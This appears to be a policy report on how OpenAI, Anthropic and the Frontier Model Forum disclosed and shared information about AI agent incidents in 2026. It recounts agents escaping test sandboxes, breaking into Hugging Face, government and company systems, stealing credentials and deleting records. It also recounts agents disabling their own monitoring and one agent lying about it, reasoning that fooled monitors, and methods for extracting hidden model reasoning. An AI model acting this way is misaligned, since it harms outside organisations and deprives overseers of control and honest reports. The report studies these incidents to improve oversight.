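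Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes. Running the model locally also kept the log, which contained stolen credentials, on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one, though a small company may lack the hardware to run it. It says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and that it told the providers about its experience.

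The refusals could have delayed the match as well as Hugging Face's recovery, because the company could not share indicators it had not extracted. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* calls it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI's alert on 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face's analysis, so OpenAI would still have discovered that its agents were out of control, but it would have had less to compare its evidence with.

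After the match, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets approved defenders use its models with fewer restrictions. Such approval helps most when it comes before an attack. A provider could, for example, approve the security teams of widely used platforms in advance, so that they don't have to prove their identity during an emergency.

### What sharing could have shortened

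Exchanging indicators could not have stopped the intrusion while OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. The agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended by 13 July, before either company had any information to share with the other.

Better detection could have stopped the intrusion. The agents discovered the 14 credentials on 10 July, about 19 hours before they first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server. If OpenAI had been watching, it could have ended the test or warned Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face could also have found the credentials itself, because they were in a public dataset on its own site.

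OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after it knew what to look for. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July reached people but did not keep the agents contained, so another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

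Sharing could have made a difference after 13 July. If Hugging Face had sent the Artifactory hostname to a group that included OpenAI when it published its notice on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server with a single search, four days before the actual match. The customer enquiry on 17 July would also have been enough if either company had thought to compare technical evidence. Sharing might have saved less time than this, because OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname, and Hugging Face was still analysing the attack when it published its notice.

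OpenAI would have gained most from an earlier match. ExploitGym was still running, and on 19 July the agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. When OpenAI made the connection, it blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. If it had done this on 16 or 17 July, it would probably not have lost its 956 secrets. Hugging Face would have learned sooner that it was not dealing with a criminal group that might sell its data or return. Owners of other accounts that the agents had used could also have found out earlier.

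An exchange open only to companies that train leading models might have left out Hugging Face, which had the evidence. Many exchanges remove the sender's name before they pass on a warning. If the warning had come that way, OpenAI would have discovered privately that its own server had been used in an attack, and would have had to decide whether to admit it. In the direct conversation on 20 July, both companies learned this at the same time.

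### JFrog and the other service owners

OpenAI already had a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities it found in other companies' software, including software it used internally. It reported one flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on 6 July, and later reported others that its agents had exploited. JFrog could reproduce them, write a fix and notify its customers.

JFrog wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* on 27 July 2026 that its cloud customers were already protected, but that those who ran Artifactory on their own servers, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reported that the release notes for the new version listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Other companies could use these identifiers to check whether they were exposed.

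JFrog presents this as a model of fast repair and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but it does not say which event it means. Agents had first used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, six weeks before OpenAI reported one, and they got out again through another flaw on 8 July. The agents kept finding new flaws even though the known ones were patched quickly.

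OpenAI did not name Artifactory in its account of 21 July. It first named the software on 28 July, the day after JFrog's post. Artifactory users who read only the first account would not have known that it concerned them. Withholding a product's name while the vendor prepares a fix is normal in coordinated disclosure, because naming it would help attackers find the flaw.

Information about the accounts the agents had used was shared less widely. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read material in the other two. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly but did not name them.

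One name became public anyway when Modal, which rents out computing power, told reporters that the agents had been active on its platform. Hugging Face then had to correct its report to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. A Modal customer had left an application open to the internet, and the agents had used it as a base for the attack. The confusion helps explain why companies might not want to be named in such a report, even when they are not at fault. In its August report, OpenAI still did not name Organization 1 and said it had found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of one customer's account.

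Direct notice reaches only the owners OpenAI has identified, and does not help anyone else check whether the agents visited them too. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains the agents' methods in detail, but it does not help them check either, because Hugging Face removed or disguised the credentials, hostnames and indicators. There are good reasons not to print live credentials or the names of internal servers, but a confidential exchange could have circulated the rest, such as the name of the Organization 1 account, to other companies' security teams.

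On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had yet said exactly when the attack took place, which any other company would need to know to search its records. Hugging Face published the dates a few days later in its detailed account.

### Disputed dates and descriptions

Press reports and OpenAI disagree about when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) put the first contact on or around 20 July, citing Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people familiar with the investigation. It also reported that Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it about the attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

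The enquiry of 17 July may have been one of them. OpenAI's staff mentioned it at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, the date of Hugging Face's notice. OpenAI's later report dates it to 17 July. Wolf may not have known about a routine question from a customer, or may not have counted it as contact about the investigation. In each account, the companies did not connect their incidents until about 20 July.

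The accounts also give different starting dates. Reuters reported that the agents tried to escape around 9 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins early on 9 July, with activity in a third-party sandbox. OpenAI's account begins on 8 July, when its logs show the agents reaching a public website. Hugging Face could not have seen that step from its own systems, so the two dates are compatible.

At first, each company also described only what it could see of how the agents got in. The Record observed in July that the companies described materially different attacks. OpenAI wrote of stolen credentials and unknown vulnerabilities, while Hugging Face wrote of a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report reconciles the two descriptions. The agents used exposed credentials to gain access to user accounts, and exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets.

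One sentence in OpenAI's post of 21 July is harder to defend. Right after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, the post says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI later said that its team had discovered an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and learned of the connection to Hugging Face only by talking to Hugging Face. Readers in July could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the whole incident on its own.

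*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts on 13 May and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the evidence in September. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the event, but the August report describes only an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents had been probing Hugging Face's network for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found a link to the July intrusion.

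Wiedermann-Moeller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing in May. OpenAI privately told Hugging Face about the activity he had found, roughly four months after it took place.

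## What OpenAI and Anthropic told outsiders about incidents in 2026

Unlike in the Hugging Face intrusion, the affected organisation had noticed nothing in several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The developer could have kept quiet, so these incidents are better evidence of what a developer does when nobody else knows what happened.

In the cases below, both companies told the affected organisations, but only months after the event. Figures in brackets are days since the previous step, and Medicare dates are in Australian time.

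| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Became public | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54) | 10 September (at least 29) | 23 September (13) | 83 days |
| Anthropic: first three intrusions | April or later | 24 July (up to 114) | 27 July (3) | 30 July (3) | Up to 117 days |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August (182 to 242) | By 9 September | 9 September | Up to 251 days |
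| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October (2) | 81 days |

In the Medicare case and Anthropic's intrusions, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. An earlier warning from another developer might have shortened this period by prompting a search, which is how Anthropic found its first three intrusions. The companies differed more after discovery, when Anthropic took three days to send its first notices and OpenAI took at least 29. Notifying a victim is separate from any formal report to a regulator under the laws of California, New York or the European Union.

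### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government presented to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

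OpenAI's security team found the breach in a retrospective review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The team had documented it by 12 August, but didn't email Services Australia until 2.42 am on 10 September. The email went to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found it during a sweep of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and spent the next few days confirming that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

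OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability" and said that OpenAI's own agent had already used it to get into a government system. An inbox for vulnerability reports is a normal place to report a flaw that a technician needs to repair. But news of the intrusion also needed to reach people who could decide whether other agencies should search their records. Services Australia handled the email as a vulnerability report, and its first internal warning to executives mentioned only "a potential vulnerability". If OpenAI had contacted the national cyber authorities directly, it might have saved most of those nine days, though not the 29 days that passed inside OpenAI.

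The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" but said there had been no broader compromise of the country's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

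OpenAI's public apology followed on 28 September. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company should have handled its response better, and sets out when it became aware of the breach, what happened and what it is changing. OpenAI named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Four days later it disclosed a hack into another agency, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), so the apology had not given Australian officials a full list.

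### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three intrusions by the next day. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week after the search began.

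All three took place in tests built by Irregular, the security company that co-led *AI Security Priorities*. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an internal research model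 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had detected the activity. It was still trying to reach the third when it published, and by September it had notified everyone affected. Anthropic also gave the relevant indicators to staff at PyPI, the only body that could see who else had downloaded the package, so that they could search their own records.

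Anthropic published three days after notice, much sooner than the 45 or 90 days usual in coordinated disclosure. It could publish that quickly partly because it left out the victims' names. It also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, which they could do without the names.

Anthropic published its July account within a week, which made it less accurate, and corrected it in several ways in a longer assessment on 9 September. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These included a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which the July post had not mentioned.

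Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. Researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in its run and editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

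The correction is useful to other developers because it identifies a weakness they may share. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another developer could test its own monitors for this weakness without any confidential data from Anthropic. Anthropic also released the transcript of the PyPI attack so that outside researchers could check its analysis.

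The fourth intrusion came to light because Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and searched more completely than it had in its own review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, had also described a new classifier that blocks a model's action if it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, and then alerts a human.

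### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious events on 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report divides them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
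- using URL-shortening services to evade the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

The best-known case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the police department's site for unsolved murders, it filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and not forwarded to detectives.

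Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its report and gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police department identified itself. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) quotes a police sergeant as saying that Anthropic had notified the department on 7 October and planned to publish that Friday.

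Leaving out names and details affects some readers more than others. A developer can learn from the report that an agent with a restricted browsing tool may route its requests through a URL shortener, and can search its own logs for that. Someone who runs a public website with a sensitive form learns that Claude has submitted such forms, but gets no indicators to look for. That person has to rely on Anthropic having found every case and contacted every owner, though Anthropic's search in July had missed one of its four intrusions.

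### OpenAI's series of misbehaviour cases

OpenAI has published more individual cases than Anthropic. It released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September and had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the events happened in May or June, so other developers typically heard about them at least two months later.

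Two cases from 20 October show what an entry can offer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. These facts are useful to a deployer even without a known cause. It can remove its agents' ability to change their own monitoring, and it knows not to rely on an agent's word about whether the agent weakened that monitoring.

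The series is much less useful for measuring how often such cases occur. OpenAI chooses which ones to publish, and 19 could be most of what it found or a small fraction. Frequency is easier to judge from Anthropic's September assessment, which gives the number of transcripts searched, the number flagged and the number of serious incidents, although Anthropic decided what counted as serious.

At least one incident became public only because journalists found it. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, in events that closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan (2026), Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew about the attack, and unnamed employees acknowledged having known about it for weeks. Of all the incidents, this one would probably have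 been the most useful to publish early. Anthropic checked its own tests within two days of reading about the Hugging Face intrusion, and another developer might have done the same before July if it had read about the wiki hijacking.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

Outside evaluators can partly make up for selective publication, because they can see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. METR examined both companies in the autumn of 2026, on different terms.

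One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided that system. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. OpenAI had restricted the earlier review of the Hugging Face intrusion more tightly, and that review did not cover the company's response.

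Anthropic gave METR access to evidence that it kept out of the published reports. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. But the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

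Readers cannot check the withheld examples, but they know from the evaluator whether those examples make things look better or worse. This is useful because readers would trust a company's own summary least on this question. It works only if the evaluator is free to say that the withheld material made things look worse.

The redactions went further in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This reason differs from protecting the victims of an intrusion. It may well be sincere, and many people worried about AI risk would agree with it, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR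 still criticised the company, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic and METR have also agreed on an independent investigation of the four intrusions. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic says its employees will be allowed to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

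### The dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute arose at OpenAI over whether employees may speak freely to an evaluator. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had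 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. Outsiders cannot say who is right without knowing what the three employees sent and what the policy allowed. Either way, an OpenAI employee who is unsure whether METR may see a document now has a strong reason not to send it. An explicit permission like the one in Anthropic's agreement would reduce that uncertainty, though Anthropic's covers only one investigation.

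### Rewards and penalties for disclosure

Publishing most clearly helped people outside the company that published. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own records, and that search led to warnings for organisations that had not known of an intrusion.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, but in the same post it used OpenAI's disclosure to compare the two companies' incidents, and nearly all the differences it listed were flattering to Anthropic. It claimed, for example, that its own incidents were closer to operational failures, but retracted that claim in September.

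There is better evidence that disclosing late harms companies. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports official anger that OpenAI had taken months to reveal the Medicare breach. OpenAI apologised for its response as well as the breach. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. A prompt email in August would have removed one of the main complaints, though it would not have prevented the inquiry.

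Anthropic's experience in October suggests the opposite. It notified the police, briefed the White House and published an account within two days, about events that it said had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the administration responded with a reporting requirement. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. A company deciding whether to voluntarily disclose a minor incident could reasonably conclude that doing so brings new obligations. But a requirement that applies to every developer reduces the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose. Anthropic might prefer that outcome, while a company that had published nothing would be worse off.

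Counting incidents also makes the companies that search most thoroughly look worse. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and OpenAI searched billions of runs, and both found embarrassing cases. A developer that keeps few logs and never reviews them will have fewer incidents to report, and news coverage that treats each disclosure as one more in a series makes that developer look safer. Publishing the size of each search next to the number of incidents would help readers who look at both.

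These comparisons can't show whether a company benefits from being open about incidents. Breaking into a national health agency's server is far more serious than a tip that ended up in a spam folder, so the different reactions may have had little to do with how promptly each company came forward. Outsiders also can't observe the incidents that a developer successfully kept secret. OpenAI got bad publicity when its silence about the German wiki failed, but a company would weigh that against however many incidents have stayed secret.

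## The Frontier Model Forum agreement between leading developers

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a private channel for warning each other about risks from their models. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share certain information about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers an attack doesn't have to tell the others.

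The Forum has had this task since its launch in July 2023. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and set up legal protections. It also practised on material that members had already published, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic released several jailbreaks and OpenAI released reports on threats it had detected.

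### What members may share

Information has to fall into one of three categories.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, indicators |
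| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy |

The Forum intends the exchange for serious risks to national security and public safety, although the first category sounds broader. A recruitment model that marks women down has a flaw and arguably lacks its "intended functionality", but the six firms did not set up the exchange for such cases.

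A capability of concern does not have to involve a flaw or an attack. For example, a developer might find in testing that its next model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Other developers would want to know so they could test their own models for the same ability. But they would also learn from the warning how good an unreleased product is, which makes this the most commercially sensitive of the three categories.

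Incidents caused by a developer's own agents fit the categories less clearly, though "model autonomy" could cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the agreement well before OpenAI's agents hijacked the German wiki, but Anthropic did not search its own tests until OpenAI's public announcement in July led it to do so. Either Anthropic had received no warning about escaping agents through the exchange, or the warning had not been enough to prompt a search.

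The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including improving safeguards, testing models, detecting threats, planning for incidents and creating training data to close a known safety gap. If Anthropic sends Google a jailbreak, Google may use it to test and harden Gemini, but not in a sales pitch about Claude's weaknesses.

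These limits protect the sender's intellectual property as well as its reputation. They may be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has studied a rival's safeguards cannot forget them when working on something else. The Forum reports that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, but has not explained how they work or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

### Why competition law applies

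Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) explains that US competition law generally bars rivals from working together except in certain circumstances, such as designing a widely used industry standard. Exchanging information can raise antitrust concerns even if nobody agrees to fix prices. For example, a developer that knows a rival will raise its prices next month can raise its own without fear of losing customers to that rival.

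If Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak and the filter that stops it, this helps both companies block an attack without helping either decide what to charge. But if Anthropic adds that the repair will delay its next model by six weeks, Google learns that it can take longer over its own model. If the two companies then agree to wait, customers get both models later, even if the companies' only motive is safety.

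The table applies this reasoning to information developers might want to share. No US agency has published such a list for AI, and the two middle rows are especially uncertain.

| Information | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, attack code, attackers' IP addresses | Low | Helps to block attacks and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Suspicious customer accounts and how they use a model | Uncertain | May reveal who a rival's customers are, and a joint decision to refuse them could look like a boycott |
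| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | Uncertain | Helps others to test for them, but reveals a future product |
| Prices, costs, release dates, agreements to delay a release | High | Lets rivals compete less |

Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that courts could treat a coordinated delay as automatically illegal because it restricts output. Even under the rule of reason, public safety is a weak defence, because courts mainly count benefits to competition.

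The rules became less clear while the Forum was preparing its agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, had published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, which covered information exchanges, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The agencies withdrew them in late 2024, a few months before the Forum's members signed. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, including on information and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). They had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security examined the problem in August.

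Companies sharing ordinary cybersecurity information once faced the same legal uncertainty. In 2014 the two agencies found that lawyers were advising companies not to share threat information with competitors, and declared that competition law was no "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The following year, Congress added an exemption from competition law as part of the liability shield for cyber threat information. Just Security argues that the exemption does not cover the newer risks from AI. State enforcers remain interested in information sharing between competitors, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

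Inside a company, this uncertainty mostly causes delays. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model has to wait for their own company's lawyers to consider the facts of the case before contacting the rival, and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Asking the agencies for an opinion in advance often takes months. The Forum's agreement helps because the lawyers have already settled the general terms for all six firms. Small developers outside the Forum have fewer lawyers and no such agreement.

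It is hard to tell how much sharing competition law prevents. Just Security calls it a central reason for the lack of cooperation, citing off-the-record remarks by developers' employees. But a company that wants to keep a flaw secret for commercial reasons can also blame competition law, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Just Security acknowledges that rivalry plays a part too. Its writers have a stake in the argument, since they drafted a proposal for a legal exemption in 2025 and support the bill that followed.

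Representative Bob Latta introduced that bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 23 July 2026, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect companies that share information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious risks to critical infrastructure, and theft or copying of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would also let companies coordinate a delay in releasing a model if they first notified the Justice Department. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it qualified. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a Senate sponsor.

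The exemption would go well beyond what the Forum's members now do. Sharing jailbreaks is probably already lawful, so the bill would mainly reassure the members' lawyers about it. Coordinated delays are much riskier, both for the companies and for competition, because a leading developer could use a shared safety concern to hold back a faster rival. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop such abuse, but it would first have to judge whether the concern was genuine.

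### What the Forum has reported

The Forum published a progress statement on 16 February 2026, nearly a year after the agreement. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks can be more useful than a single warning because the recipient can run all of them against its own model to see which work.

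The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could have either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. For example, a medical student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects the nerves. A model that refuses such questions to avoid helping the poisoner also fails to help the student. The guidance covers how models should respond to prompts about biology and cyberattacks.

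In May the Frontier Model Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example. Nor has it published any of the following:

- how many warnings members have sent, and how many each member sent
- how quickly warnings arrive, and how long recipients take to act on them
- how many of the shared attacks worked on another member's model
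- any case in which a warning prevented harm
- the text of the agreement

Without these facts, the Forum's statements could describe members sending each other new attacks every week and blocking them within hours, or one or two members occasionally handing over an old collection of jailbreaks. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) stated that the details of how the agreement worked and how members used it were unclear. The Forum has since said more about the kinds of information members exchange, but not about the amount.

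The Gray Swan prompt injection competition gives some reason to doubt that members routinely share everything useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed the Forum's agreement, but the organisers did not give any of the three the attacks on its rivals' closed models. The companies may have exchanged those attacks through the Forum, but none has said so.

The Forum planned to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May. As of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* included no results from such a pilot and no further report on the exchange.

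In November, the Forum proposed a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the ratings depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. They are modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. If all six firms adopted the ratings, a member that received a warning could tell at once how urgent it was. The Forum could also publish the number of severe jailbreaks that members had shared, which would be more informative than a total that included trivial ones.

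### Sharing to stop rivals copying models

The best-known use of the exchange involves distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In adversarial distillation, somebody copies another company's model this way without permission, usually in breach of its terms of service.

Copiers particularly want the steps a model takes to reach its answers. Developers usually hide the full reasoning, so copiers try to obtain it indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods. A copier can ask the model to show its working on a hard science problem, to improve a piece of reasoning that the copier supplies, or to mark another model's answer and explain the mark. Enough of these replies give the copier training data for its own model.

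Each request looks much like one from an ordinary customer, so developers have to look for patterns across many accounts. If a copier spreads its questions over three developers' models, each developer sees only part of the pattern. Just Security cites a list by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of information that companies could usefully compare, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one character produces a different hash, so a careful copier could avoid a match.

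On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The companies were still unsure what they could lawfully tell each other, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the report.

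The US government's first public responses differed in tone. On 16 April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the companies' effort. He said that his team monitored such matters in AI, and that he was open to "creative solutions" but had to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A week later, the White House science office promised in a memo to promote wider information sharing among American developers, as Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported. In the same memo, the office promised that the government would tell companies what it knew about foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Neither Assefi's comments nor the memo specified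 which information the companies could exchange.

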